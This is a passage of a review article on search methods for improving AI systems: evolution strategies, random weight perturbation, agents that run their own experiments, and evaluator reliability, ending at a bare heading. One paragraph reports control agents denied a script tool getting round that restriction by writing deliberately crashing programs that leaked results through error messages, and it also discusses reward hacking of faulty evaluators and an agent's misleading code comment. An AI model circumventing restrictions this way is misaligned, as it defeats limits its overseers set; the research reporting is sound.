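In the second and third searches, random search failed. Evolution, whose mutations were just as blind, succeeded because it accumulated small gains.

Language models now propose many of the candidates in searches like these. *OPTScientist* (2026) uses a group of AI agents to look for optimizers and restricts the agents to a special programming language, because unrestricted code search still produces many invalid programs.

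### Evolution strategies

Neural networks tolerate small random changes much better than programs do. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s, take advantage of this. The version that researchers now use on language models makes *N* copies of the model, adds random noise to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies. It then updates the original:

new weights = *θ* + (*α* / *N*) × (*Z*₁*ε*₁ + *Z*₂*ε*₂ + ... + *Z*ₙ*ε*ₙ)

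Here *θ* is the list of current weights, *α* sets the size of the step, and *ε*ᵢ is the noise, a list of random numbers, used to make copy *i*. *Z*ᵢ is that copy's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The update moves the weights towards the noise of copies that scored above average and away from the noise of copies that scored below it. The noise is blind because it has nothing to do with the task. The selection is unusual because no copy survives to the next round.

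Few researchers expected it to work on networks with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it with only 30 copies. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine some given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared it with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, and allowed every method the same number of scored answers. These are four of their seven models:

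| Model | Before training | Better of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model and used one setting throughout for evolution strategies. When they trained a model to give shorter answers with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, it sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a penalty for drifting from the original model. Evolution strategies did not need this penalty.

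Later papers reach different conclusions about whether 30 copies are too few or more than enough. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct method ineffective and unstable at this scale, because in a model with billions of weights, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any useful one. It therefore searches a small space built from directions that lower the error, which makes the variation less blind. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that even two copies can work, and attributes some failures to the formula for *Z*. With two copies, *Z* is always +1 for the better one and −1 for the worse, whether they differ by one answer or a hundred. Turning off that adjustment rescued runs that had collapsed.

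Another way to reduce the computation is to simplify the noise. Most of a large network's weights are arranged in grids, and a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 needs nearly 17 million random numbers for each copy. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) fill the same grid from only 8,192 random numbers by multiplying two lists of 4,096 together. According to Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, this shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the random error of the update at that size, under a simplified model. Sarkar and colleagues used it to raise a 14-billion-weight model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics questions from 13% to 30% in 12 hours on 32 chips.

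They also trained a small language model from scratch, which is harder because there is nothing useful to start from. This required far more copies. With 1,048,576 copies per step, the model predicted text slightly better than a similar-sized network trained with gradients on the same amount of data per step (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58; lower is better), but training took about 180 times as many chip-hours. The two networks also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. With only two copies per step, the model did much worse.

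A model with evolved weights can score highly without having learned anything general. In *Evolutionary System 2 Reasoning*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) evolved a 7-billion-weight model on 15 visual puzzles, and it scored higher than GPT-5 on nine of them. But the evaluator compared each candidate model's answer with the correct answer to the same puzzle, so the search could get closer to that answer without finding the rule behind it.

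### Random guesses around a pretrained model

Evolution strategies take hundreds of steps, but *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tests just one. The method makes up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict a large amount of text, and adds random noise to each copy's weights. It scores the copies on a small set of problems and keeps the best 50, which answer new questions by majority vote. The search never varies these survivors, so improvements don't accumulate.

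With the same training compute, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models of up to 8 billion weights. The comparison with PPO and GRPO favored the new method, which used 50 answers per question while the PPO and GRPO models gave only one. When Gan and Isola gave the other methods 50 votes as well, all three reached about 79% on Countdown with a 7-billion-weight model. Voting evidently accounts for much of the benefit.

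They measured how common useful changes are with a quantity they call solution density:

*δ*(*m*) = chance that score(*θ* + noise) ≥ score(*θ*) + *m*

For a given margin *m*, the density of helpful changes rose steadily with model size, from 0.5 billion weights to 32 billion. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, so Gan and Isola describe a large pretrained model as sitting in a thicket of specialists. Some of these specialists had fairly superficial skills. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised one model's accuracy by 19 percentage points by getting it to present correct answers in the required format, and by another 12.3 points by getting it to solve problems it had previously got wrong.

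In October 2026 Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but questioned the explanation. A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a score and, in these tests, picks the highest. They left all the weights alone and added a fixed random number to the score of each fragment, so that one copy might be slightly more likely to write "so" and another "but". Then they selected the best copies and let them vote, as before. These are their results for a 7-billion-weight model called OLMo 3:

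| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model, one answer | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Random weight changes, best 50 of 5,000 | 91.7% | 80.7% |
| Random fragment scores, best 50 of 1,000 | 90.7% | 81.3% |
| Ordinary random sampling, 50 votes, no selection | 92.1% | 77.7% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea of a thicket, because it involves neither altered copies nor selection. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose ordinary answers were too unreliable to vote on. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out specialists near the pretrained weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion weights. But the gains on these tasks don't require such specialists, and seem to come mainly from drawing varied answers from abilities the model already had.

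### Why pretraining helps

One reason blind search works after pretraining and fails before it may be that pretrained weights are already close to weights that produce useful behaviour. Gan and Isola tested this on small networks that predict the next point on a curve. In an untrained network, random changes to the weights barely changed the shape of the predictions. After training on many kinds of curve, similar changes produced many different continuations, some of them close to the right one. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, and random changes couldn't improve it. On language models, their method scored close to zero when it started from untrained weights, whatever the model's size.

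A head start doesn't explain how evolution strategies can keep improving a model with billions of weights for hundreds of steps. The 1/*d* penalty for searching without a gradient should make that hopeless, but it assumes that the error curves equally in all *d* directions. A model of evolution strategies from Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, makes it possible to see what happens without that assumption. Leaving out noise in the scores, and taking very small changes to the copies, the expected gain from one step is about:

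*α* × *g* − *α*² × *T* / (2*N*)

Here *g* is the steepness of the score along the gradient, and *T* is the curvature summed over all directions. The first term is progress along the gradient. The second is the damage from random movement in every other direction, and averaging over more copies reduces it.

With the best choice of *α*, the gain is *Ng*² / (2*T*). The best step along the gradient gains *g*² / (2*c*), where *c* is the curvature in that direction. Dividing one by the other gives the fraction of the gradient's improvement that evolution strategies achieve:

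*N* × *c* / *T*

If all *d* directions curve equally, *T* is *d* × *c* and the fraction is *N*/*d*. For 30 copies of a 7-billion-weight model, that is about one part in 230 million. But if only 3,000 directions curve and the rest are flat, the fraction is 30/3,000, or 1%. The penalty depends on how many directions matter to the score, and the number of weights may have little to do with it. (The formula holds only while the number of copies is much smaller than the number of directions that matter.)

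The measurements fit the second case better. Dailey and colleagues calculate that with 30 copies, each step moves a 7-billion-weight model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. Yet the model improves, and using more than about 30 copies adds little to the gain per step, so most of that random movement must be nearly harmless. Gan and Isola cite other evidence that few directions matter, including a 2026 result in which Morris and colleagues improved a model's performance at mathematics by changing only 13 numbers. Random directions are almost useless individually, as *Hyper-ES* says, but this matters much less when moving along them does so little damage.

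Pretraining may not be the reason so many directions are harmless. Dailey and colleagues also used evolution strategies, with 16 copies, to train an image network of 60,000 weights from random initial values, and the network improved steadily. Pretraining may matter more because it allows a small change to produce useful behaviour.

### Improving when every candidate is worse

Altered copies that beat the current model also seem to become rarer as the model improves. Dailey and colleagues counted these better copies at each step. A good share of the copies scored higher at the start of training, but partway through the number fell to zero and mostly stayed there. A search that accepted only improvements would have stopped at that point, yet the model went on improving for hundreds of steps. They saw this pattern in two language models and the image network, most clearly when they scored every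 copy on the same fixed set of problems.

The size of the step explains this. In the runs on the 7-billion-weight model, the update was about 11 times shorter than the change made to each copy. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the update did only about 1/120 as much damage as a typical copy's change, while the differences between the copies still showed which direction was better. Making smaller changes to the copies produced more copies that improved but slowed progress, because small random jumps in the scores hid the meaningful differences.

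Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the model a short way towards the best of the 30 copies and ignoring the rest. The model still improved, but more slowly than when every copy contributed to the update, so the other 29 scores evidently contained useful information too.

Nobody would want to use any of the copies in the later part of such a run, and they are worth testing only because the pattern of their scores shows which way to move the weights. The tests are therefore closer to explaining tests than to ranking tests, even though all the copies were generated at random.

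## Whether designed experiments improve on selection alone

In AlphaEvolve and similar searches, the language model writes each edit in one step and can't test it before the evaluator scores it. An agent, which is a language model that uses tools over many steps, can run a program on data of its own and find where it goes wrong before submitting anything. Researchers can measure how much this helps by taking the tools away.

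### The same search with and without experiments

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest comparison in *AgenticEvolve*. Their system runs three agents in parallel. Each agent edits a program and submits it to an official evaluator, which returns a score. An archive stores every submission, and the agents can read and build on each other's programs. Between submissions, an agent can also write and run up to ten scripts to measure anything it chooses. For the control runs, Peng and colleagues removed the script tool and the instructions about it. The control agents kept everything else, including the archive, the memory of their own earlier work and the budget of 90 scored submissions per run.

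One task was online bin packing, in which a program places items into bins as they arrive, without knowing what comes next. Each sequence had 120 items with sizes between 20 and 100, and each bin held 150. The score depended on the excess, the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a mathematical lower bound on the number needed. The other task was to write a rule for choosing a factory machine's next job from those waiting. Its score depended on how late the jobs finished compared with a published rule, which counts as 1. The agents knew how the official test cases had been generated but couldn't see them, so their scripts had to use cases they generated themselves.

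Peng and colleagues used three inexpensive models and also ran the evolutionary system OpenEvolve for 180 steps. These are averages over five runs, and lower is better:

| Task and model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, DeepSeek | 3.42% | 5.54% | 5.74% |
| Bin packing, GLM | 4.46% | 6.30% | 5.54% |
| Bin packing, Qwen | 3.70% | 5.98% | 6.13% |
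| Scheduling, DeepSeek | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Scheduling, GLM | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Scheduling, Qwen | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Experiments lowered the excess on bin packing by 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points. All the bin-packing searches started from a rule with an excess of 6.55%, so the agents with experiments improved on it at least three times as much as the control agents did. The advantage also held on new test cases. With only five runs per setting, the difference from the control was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons, all except scheduling with GLM.

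The control agents did not clearly beat OpenEvolve on either task, even though they could remember their earlier attempts and choose which programs to build on. In two control runs, agents also got around the restriction by writing programs that deliberately crashed and put the results of calculations into the error messages. In one of these runs, an agent ranked about 150 packing rules this way. If this made any difference, it probably helped the control, so the true effect of experiments may be slightly larger than the table shows.

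### Where a packing rule wastes space

The starting rule for bin packing, Best Fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. One GLM agent ran ten scripts before its first submission, and they show how an experiment can help in a way a score can't.

The agent first simulated Best Fit on 400 sequences. The excess was 6.46%, close enough to the official 6.55% to suggest that the simulation was accurate. The agent also recorded how much space remained in each bin at the end. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the waste.

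The next five scripts were mostly tuning. The agent gave each possible leftover space a value, adjusted the values one at a time and kept the changes that helped. This lowered the excess to 5.99%, and then progress stopped. (Two of the scripts ran out of time.)

In the seventh script, the agent estimated *U*(*L*), the average space that a bin with *L* units free now will still have free at the end. Below 20, *U*(*L*) is simply *L*. Above 20, it soon falls to between 7 and 11, because another item will probably go into the bin. This led to a new rule, which puts an item of size *s* into the bin with the highest value of:

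*U*(*L*) − *U*(*L* − *s*)

Suppose an item of size 57 arrives when one bin has 75 units free and another has 97. Best Fit chooses the first bin and leaves a useless gap of 18. In the agent's final table, *U* is 9 for both bins before the item is added, 15.1 for a gap of 18 and 7 for a gap of 40. The first bin scores 9 − 15.1 = −6.1 and the second scores 9 − 7 = 2, so the new rule chooses the second and leaves room for another item.

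More tuning brought the new rule down to 5.41% in the agent's simulation, and the official evaluator scored it at 5.39%. This was the agent's first submission, and it was already better than the 6.30% that control runs with the same model averaged after 90 submissions. The first script showed that most of the waste is in gaps too small to fill, which nobody could learn from an official score of 6.55%. The script is an explaining test because this fact helps in judging any packing rule, including rules that nobody has tried.

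### Recovering twelve equations

Peng and colleagues also tested whether experiments help an agent find the equation behind a set of data. They chose twelve problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, and the agents' scripts could use the same data as the official evaluator. The test included SR-Scientist (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025), a single agent with one tool for analysing data and another for scoring equations. It also included LLM-SR, in which a language model proposes equations without running anything itself, and the genetic programming tool PySR.

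| Method | Equations recovered, out of 12 | Scored submissions | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve with experiments | 11 | 316 | $6.54 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 6 | 3,988 | $12.12 |
| SR-Scientist | 6 | 83 | $6.59 |
| LLM-SR | 3 | 12,000 | $111.34 |
| PySR | 1 | not counted | none |

Here experiments produced better results at about half the cost, because the agents needed far fewer submissions. But each method had only one run per problem, so luck could have changed some of the results. An equation also counted as "recovered" if it had extra terms too small to matter. If only exact equations count, the final selection was right on six problems with experiments and five without. The gap narrows mostly because of the rule for picking a final answer, since the exact equation was among the candidates on eleven problems with experiments and five without.

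PySR's single success is weak evidence against random variation. It spent eight minutes on all twelve problems, while AgenticEvolve took more than five hours. On a larger set of 129 problems, Xia and colleagues found that PySR fitted 29% to within 1%, more than LLM-SR did with two of the five language models they tried. PySR could test up to 100,000 equations per problem, compared with 1,000 for LLM-SR. Random edits can still compete with a language model when scoring a candidate takes almost no computation.

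### Counting the cost of experiments

On bin packing and scheduling, experiments made each run about 2.6 to 13 times as expensive, although the most expensive setting averaged $4.48 per run. At equal cost, experiments gave better results on bin packing with all three models. On scheduling, the control agents improved with their first few submissions while the others were still spending money on analysis. With Qwen, the agents with experiments caught up after spending about as much as a whole control run cost, and they had to spend more than that with DeepSeek and GLM. Peng and colleagues did not give the control agents extra submissions to equalize total cost, so more selection might close some of the gap. Stronger models might also benefit from experiments more or less than these did.

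Which method seems better can depend on how researchers measure the budget. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) counts tokens, the text fragments that a language model reads and writes. In 600 recorded runs, an evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt, mainly because its prompt contained earlier programs. With equal token budgets, evolution beat independent attempts by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the same geometry problem. Evolution was still improving when these comparisons ended, so a larger budget might favour it more.

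In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) fixed the number of tokens at 40 million and asked whether to spend them on many programs or on more work per program. Their system, Vesper, lets an agent run, test and debug a program before submitting it. On the circle-packing problem, Vesper produced 452 programs and scored 2.63599, while OpenEvolve, using the same model, produced 1,510 and scored only 2.54142. Vesper's model calls cost more per token, so Ishibashi and colleagues also gave OpenEvolve enough tokens to match Vesper's bill of about $390. OpenEvolve then produced 4,239 programs and still scored only about 2.50, though this run seems to have used a different model.

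This is weaker evidence for experiments than AgenticEvolve provides. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each setting only twice, on one problem, and Vesper differs from OpenEvolve in several ways besides testing. Hill Sampling did almost as well on the same problem without an agent that tests its own work, so the large gap may be due more to OpenEvolve than to a general need for deeper thought.

### Whether experiments are selection in miniature

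A defender of selection could reply that many of these experiments are small generate-and-filter loops. The bin-packing agent tuned its values by making changes and keeping the ones that helped, and it tried many versions of its rule in its own simulator before submitting one. Perhaps the script tool helped only because it let the agents do more selection than the official budget allowed.

One of the twelve equation problems supports this reply. The hidden equation describes a population whose growth rises and falls at a regular frequency. The standard fitting procedure gets stuck at a wrong frequency when it begins from its usual starting point, but once the frequency is fixed, the other three constants are easy to calculate. The agents with experiments tried a range of frequencies in their scripts and kept the one with the smallest error, and two of the three found the exact equation with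 their first submission. A control agent did much the same thing through the official evaluator, where it began submitting trial frequencies at submission 54 and had the right one by submission 107. In this case the script tool mainly let agents do the same search with fewer submissions.

The bin-packing example is harder to explain that way. Before the agent measured *U*(*L*), tuning its values stopped helping at 5.99%. Afterwards, similar tuning on a different kind of rule reached 5.41%. The improvement depended on the new rule, which came from estimating how bins fill up. But this is one example that Peng and colleagues picked as an illustration, and the model might have produced the rule without measuring anything. Its understanding was also imperfect, since a comment it wrote in the program misstated how it had found the final values.

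SR-Scientist provides a better test, because an agent that loses the data-analysis tool can still propose equations, see their scores and try again. Xia and colleagues also tested what happens without a preference for good candidates. Normally, each new round begins with the best equations found so far, but in this version it begins with randomly chosen earlier ones. The table gives the share of the 129 problems that each version fitted to within 1%:

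| Model | Full system | No data analysis | Random earlier equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.6% | 35.7% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.1% | 41.1% | 26.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48.3% | 46.5% | 42.0% |

GPT-OSS depended heavily on data analysis and only a little on starting from the best equations, and the reverse was true of Qwen. This is probably because they used the tool differently. GPT-OSS tended to write code that examined where an equation's predictions went wrong, while Qwen and GLM used about 80% of their tool calls just to score equations.

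For GPT-OSS, repeated scoring was a poor substitute for analysis. That counts against the idea that experiments are only extra selection. It doesn't rule the idea out, because GPT-OSS also used the analysis tool to work out constants, and may have done some of this by trying values and keeping the best.

Merely asking a model to reason like a scientist may do little. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that writes a hypothesis about why each change should help, which the next score can support or contradict. An ablation against a minimal loop showed that this structure was not needed. Unlike a script that measures wasted space, a written hypothesis gives the agent no new information about the program.

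### An agent that measures its own bottlenecks

In long searches, measurement and selection can be hard to separate. *AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026) replaced the whole variation step of an evolutionary search with an agent that chooses which earlier programs to study, reads technical documents, tests its changes and decides when a version is ready. At NVIDIA, the agent spent seven days speeding up the code for attention, a central operation in language models, on the company's chips. It explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. The final code was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source version.

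The run involved a lot of selection, with about 40 versions coming from 500 ideas, but some of the ideas came from measuring what was slowing the program down. These chips have a limited number of registers, very fast storage that different groups of threads share. Measurements showed that one group was running out of registers and moving data into slower memory, while another had plenty to spare. The agent gave some of the spare registers to the groups with fewer, which made one type of attention 2.1% faster. It could not have told which group was short from the total running time alone.

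Chen and colleagues also compared AVO with three evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on three other tasks. With about 11 hours per task, AVO produced code that ran about 31% faster than the best rival's. They attribute this to using an agent to produce variations, but their agent could also consult documents and had a supervisor that suggested new directions when it got stuck. In a separate test on one task, removing the supervisor nearly doubled the final running time, from 18.4 to 34.6 microseconds, while removing the documents raised it only to 18.8. They did not remove the agent's ability to measure bottlenecks, so it is unknown how much those measurements contributed.

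### How well models choose AI research experiments

Writing faster code and packing bins are small parts of improving AI, where one experiment may require training a model for hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well language models choose such experiments on eight tasks, including choosing training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. The model decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while the same coding agent always writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 experts work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

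They measure efficiency with a compute multiplier:

compute the expert needed / compute the model needed to reach the same score

The multiplier is 2 if the model takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have risen more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months, so much of the recent gain has come from reaching good results sooner.

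Models can beat the experts on this measure while being less careful. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to luck. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. The models didn't succeed by inventing new methods either. None of 540 official model submissions contained a major component that was missing from the existing literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

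TasteVal didn't test a search that makes blind changes, so it can't show how much better planned experiments are than selection alone. It gives some idea of how much the models rely on a clear score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data used to check progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison disadvantaged the models because the experts had been able to see their scores.

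Both models made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it expected the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on those tests often predicted the real result poorly.

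## What can be selected without physical tests

Without physical tests, selection depends on an evaluator that runs on a computer. From most to least trustworthy, the options are proof checkers, tests and timings of programs, simulators, neural networks that predict laboratory results, and a language model's opinion. This order is rough, because a good simulator of a simple machine deserves more trust than a careless set of program tests. A model that has to write its own test can easily write a poor one, and selection then favours whatever that test rewards.

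### Proof checkers and program tests

A proof checker accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from fixed rules. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of the formal language Lean. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Removing 99.6% of the lines was safe because Lean would have rejected a shorter proof with a gap in it.

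A checker can still accept a proof of the wrong statement. Lean treats any number divided by zero as zero, so a careless translation of a claim about fractions may be provable only because of that rule. People have to check the statement themselves, though it is usually far shorter than the proof. They also have to judge whether the theorem is important, since the checker tests only whether the proof is valid. A checker gives no partial credit for a nearly correct proof, so unless somebody breaks the theorem into smaller steps, a blind search gets as little help as it did in the phrase puzzle when only the whole phrase scored.

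Tests of a program cover only the cases that somebody runs. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer for 0.3% of inputs. The chance that it passes 1,000 random tests is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so if a search produces 100 such programs with unrelated faults, about five should pass. The tests can also omit a requirement, as with the evaluator that never checked whether all 100 database transactions were in the schedule.

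Timings measure what users want more directly. The agent that sped up NVIDIA's attention code had a nearly ideal score, since people who use that code want it to run faster. But a program can be fast because it skips the work, so a timing is useful only alongside tests of the output. A timing also applies only to the chip that ran the program, and different code may be faster on another chip.

### Simulators and evolved hardware

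A simulator replaces a physical test with a model of the physics, and when it fails, it is usually because the model leaves out something that matters. *LEASH* (2026), a paper on robot safety, summarises what several groups found when they tried GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model OpenAI released in September 2026, on robot tasks. NVIDIA reported that Astra succeeded much more often than π₀.₅, a model built for controlling robots, on a set of tasks called RoboLab-120. Two other groups found similar trends on real robots, so the general pattern seems to have carried over.

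Astra also took about 285 times as long as π₀.₅ to respond to each call. That delay may not matter in a simulator, which can pause while the model computes its next action, but a real object would keep falling in the meantime. Another group, Robocurve, found that Astra was good at placing a block in a bowl but poor at fitting a puzzle piece precisely. Precise fitting depends on friction and tiny misalignments, which are among the hardest things to simulate, so a search that used only simulated scores would be least reliable on such tasks.

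Some physical effects would never occur to the person writing the simulator. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose grid of small logic cells can be rewired by loading a new string of bits. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid and gave it no clock, the regular pulse that keeps a digital circuit in step. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz signal from a 10 kilohertz one. The evaluator loaded each candidate onto the chip, fed it both signals and measured the output.

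After about 5,000 generations of 50 candidates, one circuit did the job almost perfectly. A few of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. These cells presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. The design also worked less well on another part of the chip, but about 100 more generations there repaired it. An ordinary digital simulator treats each cell as a perfect switch, so it would probably have given this circuit a very low score.

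In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, described trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself, from transistors on a circuit board. One circuit that scored well was a radio. It used tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified waves from nearby computers instead of producing its own.

In both experiments, selection found solutions that a simulator would have excluded, because they relied on properties of the real hardware that nobody had thought to model. This is an advantage of physical tests, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of what people want. Bird and Layzell's radio passed a physical test but would have stopped working in a room without computers. Thompson could have selected for designs that worked on several chips and at many temperatures, but only after realising that these conditions mattered.

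### Predicting which proteins will bind

Simulating from basic physics whether a new protein will stick to a target is slow and often inaccurate, so designers use neural networks trained on proteins with known structures. These networks can score far more candidates than any laboratory could test, but they become less reliable as candidates get further from the training data. An intensive search also tends to find candidates whose scores are too high.

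Laboratory tests can measure how often designs that pass a computer screening fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models designing proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to fit five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding, with at least one success for each target. The other 287 did not, although they had passed the same computer screening.

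The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19%, though this depends heavily on the target. OpenAI's models did much better when they started from proteins that already worked. In one test they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies), and 128 of 182 new sequences bound. For fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 new sequences still bound their targets.

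At an 11% success rate, a laboratory needs to test only about 26 designs for a 95% chance of finding one that works, if each has the same independent chance. Keefe and Szostak had estimated that about one random protein in 10¹¹ binds ATP comparably well. That was a different task, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that computer design can do nearly all of the narrowing down. Only laboratory tests could show which 35 designs worked and what the success rate was.

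OpenAI's models also improved on MotifBench, which checks designed proteins by computer. An unreleased model met the structural requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. These figures don't measure how many of the unreleased model's designs would bind anything.

Laboratory tests need a clear score too. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), a model connected to an automated laboratory proposed experiments, learned from the results and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The protein was a version of the one that makes some jellyfish glow, so success was quick and easy to see. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, told Scientific American that an experiment's design is normally much harder to score, because there is no right answer to compare it with.

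### Why the winner looks better than it is

Every evaluator makes some errors, and choosing the candidate with the highest score tends to choose one whose errors happen to be favourable. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and the random error in their scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore look about 5 points better than the average candidate, although it is no better. With 10,000 candidates, it would look almost 8 points better. Noise of this kind also spoiled the automatic search for agent designs on the AIME questions.

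Candidates usually do differ. Suppose their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the evaluator measures each of them *r* times. On average, the real share of the winner's lead is:

1² / (1² + 2² / *r*)

With one measurement each, only a fifth of the lead is real. A developer who can afford 400 measurements has to choose between testing many candidates and testing fewer of them more carefully:

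| Use of 400 measurements | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 400 candidates, once each | 6.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 candidates, 4 times each | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 25 candidates, 16 times each | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |

Testing 400 candidates once each produces the winner with the highest measured score but the worst actual performance of any testing plan compared. Someone who saw only the apparent leads would therefore choose the worst plan.

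Repeating a measurement reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct faults in the evaluator, which produce the same wrong score each time. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 happens to exploit a fault that is worth more points than any real improvement. A search that tries ten candidates has about a 1% chance of including such an exploit, while one that tries 5,000 has about a 99% chance. If an exploit is included, it wins, so a larger search can end up with a worse result than a smaller one. People usually call this reward hacking, though it can happen without anyone intending it.

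### Six control tasks with held-out episodes

*EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) shows unusually clearly how scores inside and outside a search can differ. The October 2026 study used six standard simulated control tasks. A language model wrote programs to control each system, and each search ran for ten generations of up to 50 new programs. The search kept a table of the ten best programs so far and used them to guide new programs, edits and combinations. Farmer ran ten separate searches per task, allowing up to 30,000 programs in total.

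Each program's score was its average over the same ten episodes, or trial runs. After a search had finished, Farmer tested the winner of each generation on 100 new episodes. These are the median scores of the winners from the first and last generations; higher is better on every task:

| Task | Score on search episodes | Score on held-out episodes | Searches that improved on held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
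| Balancing a pole | 500 to 500 | 500 to 500 | 0 of 10 |
| Driving up a hill | −120.3 to −114.9 | −119.2 to −107.1 | 10 of 10 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | −82.0 to −74.6 | −94.8 to −101.5 | 4 of 10 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −32.8 to 258.0 | −39.0 to 214.0 | 10 of 10 |
| Walking on two legs | −39.6 to −7.6 | −39.3 to −7.7 | 10 of 10 |
| Racing a car | 226.1 to 775.3 | 206.7 to 691.8 | 10 of 10 |

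On four tasks, every search produced a real gain on new episodes, though the gains varied widely in size. The walking programs improved in all ten searches but remained far below the target of 300, and none of the racing programs reached the target of 900.

Pole balancing shows a different problem with scores. The best programs in the first generation already scored the maximum of 500, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish between programs that reached it after that. If one of them recovered better from a hard push, for example, its score would have been no higher.

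On the jointed arm, the search score rose while the held-out score fell. The first winners scored about 13 points higher on the search episodes than on new ones, and by the last generation the gap was about 27 points. A widening gap is expected if the programs were adapting to peculiarities of the ten search episodes. But six declines and four improvements could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the search produced no demonstrable gain on this task than that it did harm.

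Farmer suggests that future searches could use more than ten episodes. This would take more computing time and might leave less for trying new programs, the same trade-off as in the example with 400 measurements. Held-out episodes can expose a program that suits only ten particular episodes, but not one that exploits unrealistic physics, because they come from the same simulator and the program would work equally well in all 110.

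### Filtering research ideas by opinion

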